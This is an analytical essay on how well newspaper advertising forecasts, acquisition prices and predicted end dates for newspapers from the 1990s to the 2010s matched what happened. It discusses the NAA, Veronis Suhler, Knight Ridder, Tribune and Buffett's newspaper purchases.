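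The Newspaper Association of America (2004) forecast 4.1% growth for 2004, and print advertising grew 3.9%. The forecast was far more accurate than either naive rule, so the method could work when the economy was growing and advertisers behaved more or less as before. However, most newspaper companies had told investors to expect growth of 4% to 6%, and most of them fell short.

For 2005 the NAA again forecast growth of 4.1%, and Groves gave two scenarios of 4.3% and 4.7%, according to MediaPost's *Newspaper Prognosticators Cautiously Optimistic Toward 2005*. Robert Coen of the agency Universal McCann, who had been forecasting advertising since 1948, predicted in December 2004 that national newspaper advertising would grow 6.8% and local 5.5%, or about 5.7% together, according to Radio Business Report's *How'd the guru do this year?* (2005). Actual growth was 1.5% for print and 2.5% with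 online advertising included, still below every forecast in the table.

Forecasters overestimated advertising growth even for a year that was nearly over. At a conference in December 2005, Conaghan put that year's growth at 3.2% and Groves at 3.4%, both including online advertising. For 2006, Conaghan forecast 4%, Groves 3.4% and the agency ZenithOptimedia 3%, according to Newswatch's *Forecaster caution on ad spending* (2005). Conaghan's forecast assumed that online advertising would grow 25.1%. It grew 31%, but print, which was about 95% of the total, fell 1.7%.

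The NAA made almost the same mistake a year later. It expected online advertising to reach $3.2 billion in 2007 and total advertising to grow 1.2%, according to MediaPost's *NAA Predicts Online Ad Revenues To Rise 22%* (2006). Online advertising came in at $3.17 billion, almost exactly as forecast. But print advertising, which the NAA had measured for half a century and expected to be flat, fell 9.4%, a loss of $4.4 billion.

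### Executives against analysts

In late 2006, senior executives at 14 privately held newspaper companies told Paul Ginocchio, who covered newspapers for Deutsche Bank, that they expected advertising revenue to grow 1% to 2% in 2007. Ginocchio reported this in *Outlook 2007* and said the companies ran about 220 dailies, or 15% of the US total. He himself forecast a 0.5% fall for the industry. Morton and Groves, who by then published a newsletter together, also expected a 0.5% fall, with print down 2%, according to Newsosaur's *Bulls, bears and ostriches* (2006).

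The analysts were closer, but only by about 2 percentage points on a miss of 7 or more. The executives had some excuse, because they were talking about their own companies, and most of their papers were in small and medium-sized towns, where advertising was holding up better than in big cities. Their expectations for online advertising are harder to defend. At least 12 of the 14 thought their online growth in 2007 would match or beat that of 2006, which Ginocchio put at over 40% for the group. Across the industry, online growth slowed from 31% to 19%.

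Two accounts from the time made Ginocchio sound more optimistic than he was. Newsosaur reported his forecast as a 0.5% rise, and MediaPost's *Newspapers Tout '07 Recovery* attributed the executives' forecast of 1% to 2% growth to Deutsche Bank. A publisher relying on the trade press would have thought the bank expected growth.

Executives expected revenue to slip by 1.5% in 2008, according to MediaPost's *Red Ink Forecast For Newspapers Next Year*, but advertising fell 16.6%. If their figure included income from readers, which barely changed, their error was a few points smaller. They also expected a 5% fall for 2007, but the fall was nearly 8%, so their 2008 forecast started from too high a base.

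### Recession or lasting change

Tim Landon, who had forecast correctly in 1997 that the internet would do little harm for three years, was running classified advertising for the Tribune Company by 2002. According to the recruitment news site Onrec, he estimated that the internet and new competition caused about 20% of the 2001 downturn and that the economic cycle caused most of it.

If Landon was right, about four fifths of the lost money should have come back. Job ads brought in just under $4 billion in 2003 and $5.1 billion in 2005, so only about a quarter of the loss since 2000 had returned by 2005, even though hiring had picked up. This comparison probably exaggerates the lasting part of the loss. Heavy hiring by internet companies made 2000 an unusually high starting point, and employers kept moving their ads online after 2001. Landon could have been roughly right about 2001 but wrong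 about what would follow.

Other evidence also suggests that recession caused most of the 2001 fall. National advertising had been growing fast partly because internet companies were buying it, and it fell when they ran out of money. Property ads, which were just as easy to put online as job ads, rose 10.9% that year. So the seven forecasters of 2001 were wrong mainly because their economic assumptions missed the recession. Their more serious mistake was to go back to forecasting growth at close to the old rates once the recession ended.

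Ginocchio explained this before most of his colleagues did. In *Advertising Revenue Outlook 2005*, an article for the newspaper brokers Dirks, Van Essen, he wrote of "structural changes, whose importance has been disguised by recession" and a halting recovery. He expected the changes to become evident in 2005. His evidence was good. Eight large papers had laid off staff in 2004, which should have been a solid year. Small-town papers were growing about two points faster than big-city ones, for reasons he called structural. Job ads could grow 30% to 40% a year in past recoveries, but he expected only 18% growth in 2005 because online job sites were taking a share.

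His numbers were much milder than his argument. He forecast that total advertising would grow 3.3% in 2005, and he had just raised that from 3.1%. It was the lowest forecast for the year in the table and the nearest to the result, but it was still too high. Job ads grew 12% by his own later estimate, so even his reduced figure for them was too optimistic. He also expected property ads to decline, and they kept rising for another year. (He did note that this category kept beating his expectations.)

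Fine came to a similar view during 2005, calling it "a fact" that classifieds were better online in *Wall Street Sours on Newspaper Stocks as Threats from the Internet Multiply*. She cut her forecasts of advertising growth to 2.4% for 2005 and 2.0% for 2006. A year and a half earlier, she had expected more than 6% for 2005. The 2.4% forecast was almost exactly right if online advertising is included, though she made it after the year had started. She expected "a gentle long term descent", with no "cliffs on the horizon", and forecast that profit margins would slip from about 22% in 2005 to 20% in 2010. She wondered whether she was being too conservative, and thought a better economy might improve the numbers.

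In late 2006 Ginocchio estimated how fast online advertising would have to grow if the change was permanent. He assumed print revenue would shrink 2% to 3% a year while costs rose about 2%. Online advertising would then have to grow 25% a year for several more years, until it made up perhaps a fifth of revenue, before profits could improve. He did not expect this until 2010 or later. His logic was sound, but he assumed far too slow a decline in print. Print advertising fell 18% in 2008 alone, and online advertising shrank in 2008 and 2009. By 2010 online was still only 12% of newspaper advertising, even though print advertising had halved.

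The economy-based method failed most clearly in 2007. In *Outlook 2008*, the Wachovia analyst John Janedis estimated that advertising had fallen 7.4%, after he had predicted a fall of 0.6%. He noted that this had happened "in a decent macroeconomic environment". The 2001 forecasters could blame a recession they had not been told was coming, but there was no recession for most of 2007. By February 2008, newspaper executives no longer expected the old link between advertising and the economy to return in full any time soon.

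### The five-year forecasts of VSS

VSS sold its *Communications Industry Forecast* every summer, and in 2001 it cost $1,995. The forecasts covered every medium from radio to video games, and the trade press took them seriously. The bank made its money from deals between media companies, so optimistic forecasts did not hurt its main business.

| Edition | Forecast for newspapers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
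| 2000 | Advertising up 6.5% a year from 1999 to 2004, or 37% in total | Up 1% in print, or 4% with online |
| 2001 | All spending on dailies up 3.4% a year from 2000 to 2005, or 18% | Up about 1.5% |
| 2003 | Up 6.3% a year from 2002 to 2007, or 36% | Advertising down 4% in print, or up 3% with online |
| 2007 | Print advertising of $60bn in 2011 | $20.7bn, dailies only |
| 2008 | Down 2.4% a year from 2007 to 2012, or 11% | Advertising down 51% |

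The results are NAA figures for daily papers, and their definitions do not exactly match those of the forecasts. Veronis Suhler's *Media Companies Will Represent Fastest-Growing U.S. Industry Through 2004* (2000) forecast growth from $52.2 billion in 1999, including $6.3 billion from weekly papers, to $71.5 billion in 2004. This was too high even after allowing for the weeklies. If they had kept growing at their 1999 rate of 8.7%, they would have brought in about $9.6 billion in 2004. Adding that to the dailies' print and online advertising gives about $58 billion, nearly $14 billion less than forecast.

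VSS was confident partly because it expected the number of adults over 35, who read newspapers more than younger people did, to rise 6.8% in five years, according to MediaPost's *Newspaper Outlook Promising* (2000). This would help only if people who had grown up without the newspaper habit acquired it as they aged. VSS also expected the first circulation increase in 12 years, but a year later it reported that daily circulation had fallen 0.6% in 2000.

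VSS also based its forecasts on recent growth. Newspaper advertising grew 6.3% a year from 1994 to 1999, and VSS forecast 6.5% a year for the next five years. National advertising jumped 17.7% in 1999, partly because of internet companies, and VSS expected it to keep growing 8.7% a year to $10.2 billion. National advertising was $7.2 billion in 2002, after many of those companies had failed.

The bank's forecast of internet advertising was only about two years early, if its two totals cover the same things. It forecast $24.4 billion for 2004, and its own later figure for 2006 was $23.7 billion. VSS was wrong about where the internet's advertising money would come from. It thought that online advertising could grow more than fivefold while newspaper advertising grew by more than a third. It knew that newspapers had "lost some classified and real estate advertising", but expected them to win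 much of it back on their own websites.

A year later VSS cut its internet forecast to $9.9 billion for 2005. It also lowered its newspaper forecast, to growth of 3.4% a year. That figure covers total spending on daily papers, including what readers paid, according to Writers Write's *Veronis Suhler Forecasts Media and Publishing Industry Rebound* (2001). Leo Kivijarv, who ran the bank's publications, called 2001 a slowdown and "not a recession", according to MediaPost's *The Most Promising Ad Forecast*. He expected a strong 2002 because advertising had rebounded the year after similar downturns.

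In 2003 VSS admitted that the rebound had not come. Total advertising had grown 1.2% in 2002, not the 2.9% VSS had forecast. Jack Clarke, a managing director, blamed corporate scandals and the threat of war, and said companies now had fewer reasons to hold back. The new edition forecast that newspapers would return to growth of 6.3% a year, according to MediaPost's *Veronis' Advertising '03*. VSS explained its bad forecast by the events of that year and kept its method, much as the NAA did.

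The 2007 edition was widely reported as bad news for newspapers, because VSS predicted that internet advertising would overtake newspaper advertising in 2011. Abbey (2007), on the Poynter site, gives the forecasts as $62 billion for online and $60 billion for print. The $60 billion covers only printed newspapers, because VSS counted newspapers' own websites as part of the internet (ClickZ, *Newspaper Ad Sellers See Online Counterparts Closing Fast*). It also seems to include weeklies, as in 2000. Even if weeklies had earned $10 billion in 2011, print advertising in dailies and weeklies together would have been about half of the forecast.

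The forecast was far too optimistic, though it seemed gloomy. VSS was right that the internet would overtake newspapers, but it expected this to happen because online advertising would grow quickly while print held steady. By 2010 daily papers' print advertising had fallen to $22.8 billion, less than the bank's figure for internet advertising in 2006, so the internet would have overtaken them even if online advertising had not grown after 2006. VSS also expected newspapers' own sites to earn $8.1 billion in 2011, according to MediaPost, but they earned $3.2 billion.

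VSS claimed in 2007 to make the industry's most accurate forecasts, with an error within 2% in nine of the previous ten years, according to HispanicAd's *Shift to Alternative Media strategies will drive U.S. Communications spending growth* (2007). The claim may well be true of total communications spending, which was $885 billion in 2006. But that total hardly changes when an advertiser moves money from a newspaper to a website, so a forecast could get it nearly right and entirely miss the shift that newspaper owners needed to know about.

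VSS first forecast a long decline for newspapers in 2008, after their revenue had been falling for two years. It expected newspapers to shrink by 2.4% a year and its other 19 segments to avoid a decline over the period, according to the data site MarketingCharts. The newspaper figure probably included income from readers, but even with that income counted, newspapers lost about 40% of their revenue by 2012. In early 2009, after the financial crisis, VSS revised its forecast to a 16.2% fall in newspaper spending that year, according to HispanicAd's *VSS revises forecast for Media and Communications Industry* (2009). Advertising and circulation revenue together fell by a little over a fifth that year. In summer 2009, VSS still attributed the industry's problems largely to the economic cycle, which it said was making structural changes worse, according to HispanicAd's *VSS 2009-2013 Forecast*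 (2009).

### Forecasts that the decline was ending

Some pessimistic forecasters still underestimated the decline. In 2008 the research firm eMarketer called newspapers' business model broken, according to Adweek. It forecast revenue of $37.9 billion for that year, which was accurate to within $100 million, and $28.4 billion by 2012. Revenue fell below that in 2009 and was $22.3 billion in 2012. A shorter-range forecast was much more accurate. In September 2009 a writer at Nieman Lab predicted that year's revenue to within $64 million of the actual $27.6 billion, but more than eight months of the year had already passed.

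When the 2009 figures came out, Sturm said that the fall in print classifieds was continuing to moderate. Total advertising had fallen 24% in the fourth quarter, after falling 28% or 29% in each of the previous three. Sturm was right that the worst was over, but advertising still fell by between 6% and 7.5% in each of the next four years. That was slower than in the crash, but about as fast as the 2007 fall that had shocked the industry.

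In January 2014 the media consultant Jack Myers wrote in MediaVillage's *Print Media Prospects are Positive* (2014) that the steep declines in print advertising "appear to be at an end" and that prospects were better than they had been in two decades. He forecast that newspaper advertising would fall only slightly, from $24.7 billion in 2013 to $23.5 billion in 2020. His 2013 total was higher than the $20.7 billion in the NAA's old series, so he was evidently using a broader definition.

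Myers expected print advertising to fall 4% in 2014 and about a third by 2020. In Pew's series it fell 5.4% in 2014, so he was fairly close for that year. The stability in his forecast came from digital advertising, which he expected to grow 17% in 2014 and reach $9.9 billion by 2020. In Pew's series it grew 2.5% in 2014. By 2022, print and digital newspaper advertising together came to $9.8 billion.

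## Prices paid for newspaper companies, 1993 to 2020

Analysts who overestimated revenue could publish a new forecast the next year, but buyers of newspaper companies had staked hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on similar expectations. The prices they paid can be turned into rough forecasts of growth or decline.

### How to read a forecast from a price

A buyer pays for the cash a business will produce in future. If that cash grows or shrinks at a steady rate, the value of the business is:

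value = yearly cash flow / (required return − growth rate)

In *Warren Buffett's 1991 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned the *Buffalo News*, calculated how expected growth affected the value of a newspaper or television station. Buyers had assumed that earnings would grow 6% a year forever with no extra investment. If a buyer wanted a 10% annual return for taking the risk, after-tax earnings of $1 million were then worth $1 million / (0.10 − 0.06), or $25 million. If earnings merely rose and fell with the economy, the growth rate was zero and the same $1 million was worth $10 million. A newspaper could therefore lose 60% of its value before its profits fell, because buyers had stopped expecting growth.

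The formula can also be used to work out the growth rate a buyer expects from the price paid. Suppose a buyer pays ten times yearly cash flow and requires a 9% return. The required return minus the growth rate is then 10%, so the buyer expects cash flow to shrink by about 1% a year. Newspaper advertising revenue fell about 13% a year from 2006 to 2011. A business whose cash flow shrank that fast forever would be worth 1 / (0.09 + 0.13), or about 4.5 times its cash flow, less than half of what the buyer paid.

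This calculation is greatly simplified, because no business shrinks at the same rate forever and advertising revenue is not cash flow. Profits can fall faster than revenue, though staff cuts and steady income from readers can limit the drop. The result also depends on the return the buyer required, which nobody outside the deal knows. At a price of ten times cash flow, a buyer who required a 7% return expected cash flow to fall 3% a year, and one who required 12% expected it to grow 2% a year.

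The largest distortion comes from quoting prices as multiples of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), as dealmakers usually do. This makes buyers look more cautious than they were, because some of EBITDA goes on tax and new equipment and the owner can't take it out. If those take 40%, a price of ten times EBITDA is about 17 times the cash that is left, and a buyer who wants a 9% annual return must expect that cash to grow by about 3% a year.

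### The sale of Knight Ridder

Share prices can also be read as forecasts. Knight Ridder's shares peaked at just under $80 in April 2004 and had fallen by a third, to $53, by the end of October 2005, even though the industry's advertising revenue hit a record that year. In the year to July 2005, Tribune's shares fell from $42 to $35 and the New York Times Company's from $42 to $32. *Sherman's March* (Layton 2006) reports that Knight Ridder was trading at about eight times cash flow. With a required return of 9%, that implies that cash flow would decline by 3.5% a year.

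Bruce Sherman thought investors had become too gloomy about newspapers. His firm, Private Capital Management, held 19% of Knight Ridder and had put about 14% of the $30 billion it managed into newspapers, a larger commitment than any other institutional investor's. He had paid about $65 a share on average. On 1 November 2005 he wrote to the board demanding an auction. In the letter (Private Capital Management, 2005), he complained of a "significant and persistent disparity" between the share price and the fair value of the company's assets. He also listed the movement of advertising money to other media among Knight Ridder's problems, so he knew about the threat and still thought the price was too low.

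Other large shareholders agreed with him. Harris Associates, which held about 8%, thought a buyer might pay 12 or 13 times cash flow, the going rate in recent deals. Thirteen times cash flow would have been about $91 a share and implied growth of a little over 1% a year. A Morgan Stanley analyst thought a buyer could profit at $70 a share by cutting 5% of the newspaper jobs and $85 million of other costs. By that estimate, a bidder could justify the price without expecting revenue to grow.

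Many people disagreed. Tully (2005), in *Shrewd Investors, Caught in the Muck*, asked how such a successful investor had got stuck in a business that "seems destined for dreary decline". Some Wall Street analysts doubted that Knight Ridder would find many buyers, according to *Investor Provokes Newspaper Debate* in the Los Angeles Times.

McClatchy agreed to buy Knight Ridder in March 2006 for $4.5 billion in cash and shares, and took on about $2 billion of its debt. The $6.5 billion total was 10.2 times EBITDA according to *McClatchy Will Be #2* (2006), a newsletter from the brokers Dirks Van Essen, and 9.5 times according to McClatchy, which allowed for Knight Ridder's other assets. The newsletter opened with "So much for the doomsayers of the newspaper industry", but its figures show that buyers had become more cautious. Pulitzer had sold for 13.5 times EBITDA a year earlier, and Central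 Newspapers and Times Mirror for about 13 times in 2000.

Knight Ridder's shareholders received about 25% more than the share price when the company went up for sale, according to the Mail & Guardian's *McClatchy newspaper to buy Knight Ridder chain* (2006). That is roughly $67 a share, so Sherman got back a little more than he had paid. He had forced the sale because he believed newspapers were undervalued, and he avoided a large loss because McClatchy overvalued them. He did not avoid losses on all his newspaper holdings. His firm, which had once held 37.6% of McClatchy and 15.1% of the New York Times Company, later sold all its newspaper shares, Media Moves reported.

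McClatchy expected the deal to reduce earnings per share in the first year and add to profit by 2008, according to Oneindia (2006). *McClatchy to sell 12 papers* (Sutel, 2006) reported that its chief executive, Gary Pruitt, thought the papers were ready to rapidly expand their internet and direct-mail businesses. He kept 20 papers in fast-growing places and put the other 12 up for sale, including the *San Jose Mercury News*. Staff there took this as a vote of no confidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Breaking News Is Bad for San Jose Mercury News*.

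Choosing papers by local growth was a reasonable rule, but it favored markets with housing booms just before property advertising collapsed. The booms were unusually large in Miami and Sacramento, both McClatchy markets. In 2007 McClatchy wrote down the value of its newspapers by about $3 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2020.

### Other deals

Where a multiple of EBITDA is available, the table gives the growth rate the price implies at a required return of 9%. The last column covers the companies as well as their newspapers, so it reflects how much each buyer borrowed.

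| Year | Buyer and business | Price | Times EBITDA | Implied growth a year | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | New York Times Company, *Boston Globe* | $1.1bn | | | Sold for $70m in 2013 |
| 1997 | McClatchy, Cowles Media | $1.4bn | | | Main paper sold for $530m nine years later |
| 2000 | Tribune, Times Mirror | $7.2bn | 12.9 | +1.2% | Tribune bankrupt in 2008 |
| 2005 | Lee Enterprises, Pulitzer | $1.5bn | 13.5 | +1.6% | Lee bankrupt in 2011 |
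| 2006 | McClatchy, Knight Ridder | $6.5bn | 10.2 | −0.8% | Written down in 2007, McClatchy bankrupt in 2020 |
| 2007 | Sam Zell and an employee share plan, Tribune | $8.2bn | | | Bankrupt within a year |

The *Globe*'s price fell 94% between 1993 and 2013. The New York Times Company also kept the paper's pension obligations, so the true sale price was even lower. But comparing the two prices leaves out the profits the company collected from the *Globe* through the 1990s, the most lucrative decade newspapers ever had. The 1993 price may have been a fair forecast of the paper's value in 2000, even though it was a poor forecast of its value in 2013.

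McClatchy's experience in Minneapolis should have been a warning. It bought Cowles Media, owner of the *Star Tribune*, and The New York Sun's *McClatchy Buying Knight Ridder* cites that deal as proof that the company could handle a large purchase. In December 2006, nine months after agreeing to buy Knight Ridder, McClatchy agreed to sell the *Star Tribune* for little more than a third of what it had paid for Cowles. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because McClatchy had already sold other Cowles businesses. But Pruitt accepted a much lower valuation for one large city paper while still counting on the others to grow.

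The Tribune deal was the most extreme. Sam Zell, a property investor, put in $315 million of his own money, and the company borrowed nearly all the rest, leaving it with about $13 billion of debt. He agreed to the deal in April 2007 and closed it that December. By then advertising had been falling for a year, which showed that the forecasts for 2007 were wrong. Tribune filed for bankruptcy in December 2008.

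### What borrowing and the 2008 crisis explain

The same forecasting error did more damage to buyers who had borrowed, and it could bankrupt them. Suppose two buyers each paid $100 million for a newspaper, one in cash and the other with $70 million of borrowed money, and each paper's value then fell to $62 million. The cash buyer would have lost $38 million but would still own a profitable paper. The other would have lost the whole $30 million stake and would owe more than the paper was worth. Buffett had raised the danger in his letter for 1991, when he noted that most publicly owned media companies had debts of five or more times their yearly net income.

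The effect of the financial crisis is harder to separate from the lasting decline, because both reduced advertising revenue at the same time. Revenue was falling by 6% to 8% a year both just before and just after the crash. If it had fallen 7% every year from 2006, it would have been about $34 billion in 2011, but it was $23.9 billion. By this rough estimate, the steady decline accounts for about three fifths of the revenue lost between 2006 and 2011, and the crash for the rest.

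The 7% may include some effects of the housing slump and the weak recovery, so the crisis could explain more. But a business shrinking 7% a year is worth only 6.25 times its cash flow at a 9% required return, so McClatchy would have overpaid by more than half even without a crash. It took its $3 billion write-down before the crash, and the *Globe* sold for $70 million four years after the recession ended.

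### Buffett's forecasts and his trades

Buffett bought most of his newspapers after the crisis and didn't need to borrow, so neither excuse applies to him. He also put his expectations in writing.

In his 1990 shareholder letter, written early in 1991, Warren Buffett guessed that the drop in media profits was partly a permanent loss of value and not just an unusual cycle. He expected media businesses to "prove considerably less marvelous" than he, the industry or its lenders had thought a few years before. He wrote that newspapers were losing the power to raise prices because advertising was growing slowly, retailers that hardly advertised were taking sales from those that did, and advertisers had more places to spend their money. He admitted that he had not predicted the downturn. He also forecast that earnings at the *Buffalo News* would fall substantially in 1991, and they fell 16% before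 tax.

The letter described a structural decline early and accurately, without mentioning the internet. It was of little use for timing, because the boom of the 1990s was still to come. Buffett wrote that his media holdings had lost value, but he kept the largest ones because Berkshire had a rule against selling such businesses merely to earn more elsewhere.

His letter for 2006 was blunter. In *Warren Buffett's thoughts on the newspaper industry*, Buffett (2007) wrote that the fall in the Buffalo paper's profits would "almost certainly continue", and that a newspaper's website could earn at most a small fraction of what a print monopoly once had. Both forecasts were right. He also expected rich people to buy newspapers for prestige or civic duty, as they bought sports teams. In 2013 John Henry, the principal owner of the Boston Red Sox baseball team, bought the *Globe*, and Jeff Bezos bought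 the *Washington Post*. But Buffett also thought he would find a sustainable business model in Buffalo.

Warren Buffett told Berkshire's annual meeting in May 2009 that "we would not buy" most American newspapers "at any price", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Buffett offers bleak outlook for US newspapers* (2009). Two and a half years later he bought the *Omaha World-Herald*, and by early 2013 Berkshire had acquired 28 dailies for $344 million. In *Warren Buffett’s 2012 Shareholder Letter* he still predicted that the industry's circulation, advertising and profits would decline. But he said that nothing could replace a good local paper in a close-knit community, and that revenue at his six small dailies had held level that year. He expected "modest erosion" in his own papers' earnings and said he would buy more only at a very low multiple of earnings.

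The formula shows why a pessimist might buy newspapers. *Fortune* (2013) reported that Buffett had paid about two times cash flow for the papers of Media General, a chain based in Virginia. At that price, a buyer would earn a 9% return even if cash flow fell about 40% a year. If it fell 13% a year, the papers would be worth more than twice what he paid. But *Fortune* also calculated that Berkshire had paid about one times yearly sales for all its newspapers together, when shares in the New York Times Company sold for 60% of sales. Berkshire must have paid a much higher multiple for some of the other papers than for Media General's.

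Buffett told his editors in May 2012 that "Berkshire buys for keeps", except when a business faces unending losses. He called that a remote prospect for nearly all his dailies, according to CJR's *Audit notes* (2012). By February 2017 he thought most newspapers were doomed, including his own, Ingram (2017) reported in *Fortune*. In 2018 he was surprised that the decline had not let up, according to Carrier Management (2020). A year later he told an interviewer that the industry had gone from monopoly to "toast", according to Fox Business' *Warren Buffett thinks newspapers are 'toast'*.

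In January 2020 Berkshire agreed to sell 30 dailies and the *Buffalo News* to Lee Enterprises for $140 million. Buffett said he was selling because Lee, which had managed most of the papers since 2018, was "best positioned to manage through the industry’s challenges". His exception for unending losses did not apply, since the 30 dailies had made a net profit of $14.9 million in 2019 (Lee Enterprises, 2020). Their EBITDA was $47.4 million. The deal valued the *Buffalo News* at $10 million, so Lee paid about 2.7 times EBITDA for the 30 dailies.

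Poynter (2020) judged that Buffett "took a bath" on the value of the papers. He had paid $150 million for the *World-Herald* and $145 million for the Media General group alone, but he had also collected the papers' profits. If the dailies earned their 2019 EBITDA in each of the seven years from 2013, the total was about $330 million, close to the $344 million he had paid for the first 28. Tax, equipment and later purchases would reduce that total. The sale price would add to it, as would the buildings, which Berkshire kept and rented to Lee for $8 million a year. He may have roughly broken even, a poor result for Buffett but far better than McClatchy's.

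Berkshire also lent Lee $576 million for 25 years at 9%, to pay for the papers and replace Lee's older debts. The interest came to about $52 million a year, more than the 30 dailies had earned before interest, tax and depreciation. A lender gets paid before the owners do, so the loan was a way for Berkshire to keep earning money from newspapers while expecting them to shrink.

He had exempted the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* from his 2019 verdict. In the fourth quarter of 2025, his last as chief executive, Berkshire bought a stake worth about $350 million in the New York Times Company, according to PBS News (2026). His successor, Greg Abel, tripled the number of shares within three months, and the *Miami Herald* reported that Berkshire held about 9.4% of the company.

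### Whether markets did better than executives

Investors turned pessimistic sooner than executives. Knight Ridder's shares had lost a third of their value before the industry's revenue began to fall, while the NAA was still forecasting growth. The executives Ginocchio surveyed were still forecasting growth a year later. Frontline's *what you should know about the newspaper industry*, from February 2007, reported that some leading analysts were telling clients to avoid newspaper shares until growth was certain, even though Gannett's profit before tax was still 21% of its revenue.

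The share price was still a weak forecast of the industry's decline. The 3.5% yearly decline it implied in 2005 was about a quarter of the fall in advertising that followed. Investors had also missed earlier signs. Knight Ridder traded in the low to mid $50s when Sherman began buying in 2000 and rose to nearly $80 by April 2004, while the industry's job advertising more than halved between 2000 and 2003.

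Under the formula, a one-third fall in a share price, from 12 times cash flow to eight, requires investors to lower their expected growth rate by only about four percentage points. The price would have fallen in the same way if investors had expected the same revenue but demanded a higher return because newspapers had become riskier.

Purchase prices overrepresent optimists, because the most optimistic bidder usually wins an auction. McClatchy's price is evidence of what Pruitt expected, not of what the executives who stayed out expected. Every deal also had an insider who sold. Thomson Newspapers, where a vice president had dismissed electronic delivery in 1994, sold its papers in 2000 at prices ranging from ten times EBITDA to the mid-teens. Its parent company was moving into electronic information for professionals, so it may have sold because it had better uses for the money, not because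 it expected newspapers to collapse.

Some executives acted on their public optimism by buying more newspapers. Dean Singleton, who ran the privately owned MediaNews Group, said in November 2005 that stock analysts could not tell cyclical problems from lasting ones and that the industry "will bounce back", according to Newswatch's *The News Hounds* (2005). He bought the *Mercury News* from McClatchy in 2006. His holding company filed for bankruptcy in January 2010.

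## Predicted dates for the end of newspapers, 1993 to 2011

While Dean Singleton and other executives were buying newspapers because they expected a recovery, other people, most of them outside the industry, were predicting the year newspapers would disappear. The outsiders chose dates that were too early, and insiders forecast too much revenue.

Publishers had heard such forecasts before the internet. In an AJR column, *Playing to Their Strengths*, Rieder (1999) recalled that in 1981, soon after launching CNN, Ted Turner told a convention of publishers that newspapers were dinosaurs and would be a fond memory in ten years or so. By 1991, newspapers' advertising revenue was twice what it had been in 1980.

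### Crichton's ten years

In April 1993 the novelist Michael Crichton, author of *Jurassic Park*, gave a speech to the National Press Club that he later adapted for *Wired*. He thought the mass media as people then understood them would likely be "gone within ten years. Vanished, without a trace." He said he meant the word "extinction" literally, according to CBS News' *Michael Crichton Predicted Media Demise*.

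Crichton's prediction about the *New York Times* was less definite than the version people often remember, in which the paper would be dead by 2003. He asked which great American institution would be "the GM or IBM of the '90s", obsolete and refusing to change, and suspected that one answer was the *Times* and the commercial television networks. General Motors and IBM had both lost customers and billions of dollars by 1993, but neither had vanished. So he predicted extinction for the mass media in general and something more like a long slump for the *Times*.

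Crichton's general prediction failed. By 2003 print advertising brought in about $45 billion, 50 percent more than in 1991. He was closer on the technology. He expected "artificial intelligence agents" to search databases and assemble a personal front page for him, and software now chooses much of the news people see. But he expected readers to pay high prices for this, and most of them get it free.

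Fourteen months before the deadline, the press critic Jack Shafer revisited Crichton's forecast in Slate's *Who You Calling Mediasaurus?* and noted that the *Times* was still publishing daily. Crichton replied by email that he doubted he was wrong and that "it's just too early". He blamed slow connections and badly designed websites, and said news had become worse since 1993 as conglomerates turned it into entertainment. Shafer answered that worse news should have brought the end sooner.

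Six years later Shafer changed his verdict. In Shafer (2008), *Michael Crichton, Vindicated*, he judged that the prediction "now looks on target" and wrote that Crichton had prophesied the death of "specifically the New York Times and the commercial networks". The *Times* was still publishing daily, as it had been in 2002, but industry advertising had begun to fall steeply. CBS News was also generous that year, calling Crichton prescient and his timetable off "a bit" when the forecast was five years overdue.

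### Grove's three years

In April 1999 Andy Grove, chairman of the chipmaker Intel, told the American Society of Newspaper Editors that its members were where Intel had been "three years before the roof fell in". Intel's crisis came in the mid-1980s, when Japanese companies undercut its prices for memory chips. It stopped making them, laid off thousands of people and then grew far larger by making processors. Taken literally, Grove's comparison implied a crisis in about 2002 that newspapers could survive if they changed what they sold.

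The society's magazine, *The American Editor*, covered the speech in May, and the Shorenstein Center's Riptide archive describes it as "ominous." Grove's audience was already nervous. In a column published in April, the same month as the speech, Rieder detected "a whiff of desperation" in newspapers' attempts to reinvent themselves. But he also pointed to their healthy profits and advised them to exploit their strengths in depth and context. He praised John Carroll, then editor of the *Baltimore Sun*, for telling an awards dinner that a newspaper could have more influence in a community than all its electronic competitors combined. Rieder's advice was good for journalism but offered no help with classified advertising.

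In November 2000 National Public Radio introduced a commentary by Schoenstein (2000), *Newspaper Business*, as a response to Grove's prediction of "the demise of newspapers within three years". Unless Grove had said something stronger in the meantime, his warning of a crisis had become a prediction that newspapers would die. The deadline had also moved from April 2002 to late 2003, because listeners would have counted three years from the broadcast.

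The speech was wrong as a prediction of newspapers' death. Its warning looked excellent in April 2002, after job advertising had dropped 35% in a year, but poor in 2005, when total advertising set a record. Advertising collapsed between 2007 and 2009, eight to ten years after the speech.

### Meyer's straight line

Philip Meyer, a reporter turned professor who wrote *The Vanishing Newspaper*, was better placed than Crichton or Grove to make a forecast. He used the University of Chicago's General Social Survey, which asks American adults how often they read a newspaper. The share who said every day fell from 69% in 1972 (Demo Memo, 2022) to 53% in 1990 and 37% in 2000 (Demo Memo, *Everyday Newspaper Readers Are Disappearing*, 2019). Meyer extended the trend as a straight line, which reached zero in April 2043.

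A date found by extending a straight line depends heavily on which years are used. A line through the 1972 and 1990 figures reaches zero in about 2050, one through 1972 and 2000 in 2032, and one through 1990 and 2000 in 2023. Meyer used many more surveys, so his date was steadier than any of these, but the data could not justify naming a month.

Rupert Murdoch, whose News Corporation owned papers on three continents, told American editors in April 2005 that extending Meyer's line put the last reader in "April, 2040, to be exact". Murdoch (2005), in *The Challenge Of Becoming A True Digital Native*, used the date to shake them out of complacency, then said he was still confident about print. Within weeks *The Economist* attributed April 2040 to Meyer himself, in a passage that Borges (2005) copied. Meyer gave October 2044 in an interview with Farhi (2005), *A Bright Future for Newspapers*,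 and called it "an attention-getting device". In 2008 the *New Yorker* wrote that Meyer "predicts" that the final copy will land on a doorstep in 2043, according to *The News Business* (2008). The difference of a few years hardly matters, but writers had begun to treat an illustration of a trend as a prediction.

In his 2008 article, Meyer said readers had misunderstood him. Publishers would not keep printing until one reader was left, he wrote, and the industry would "lose critical mass and collapse long before then". He also distrusted extending the decline in a straight line. When he counted adults who read a paper at least once a week, the decline almost stopped in the 1980s, then resumed. Newsrooms had grown from 43,000 people in 1978 to a peak of 56,900 in 1990, and he concluded that bigger staffs had kept people reading. That is possible, but advertising revenue doubled in the 1980s,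 so newspapers could afford more reporters whether or not this affected readership.

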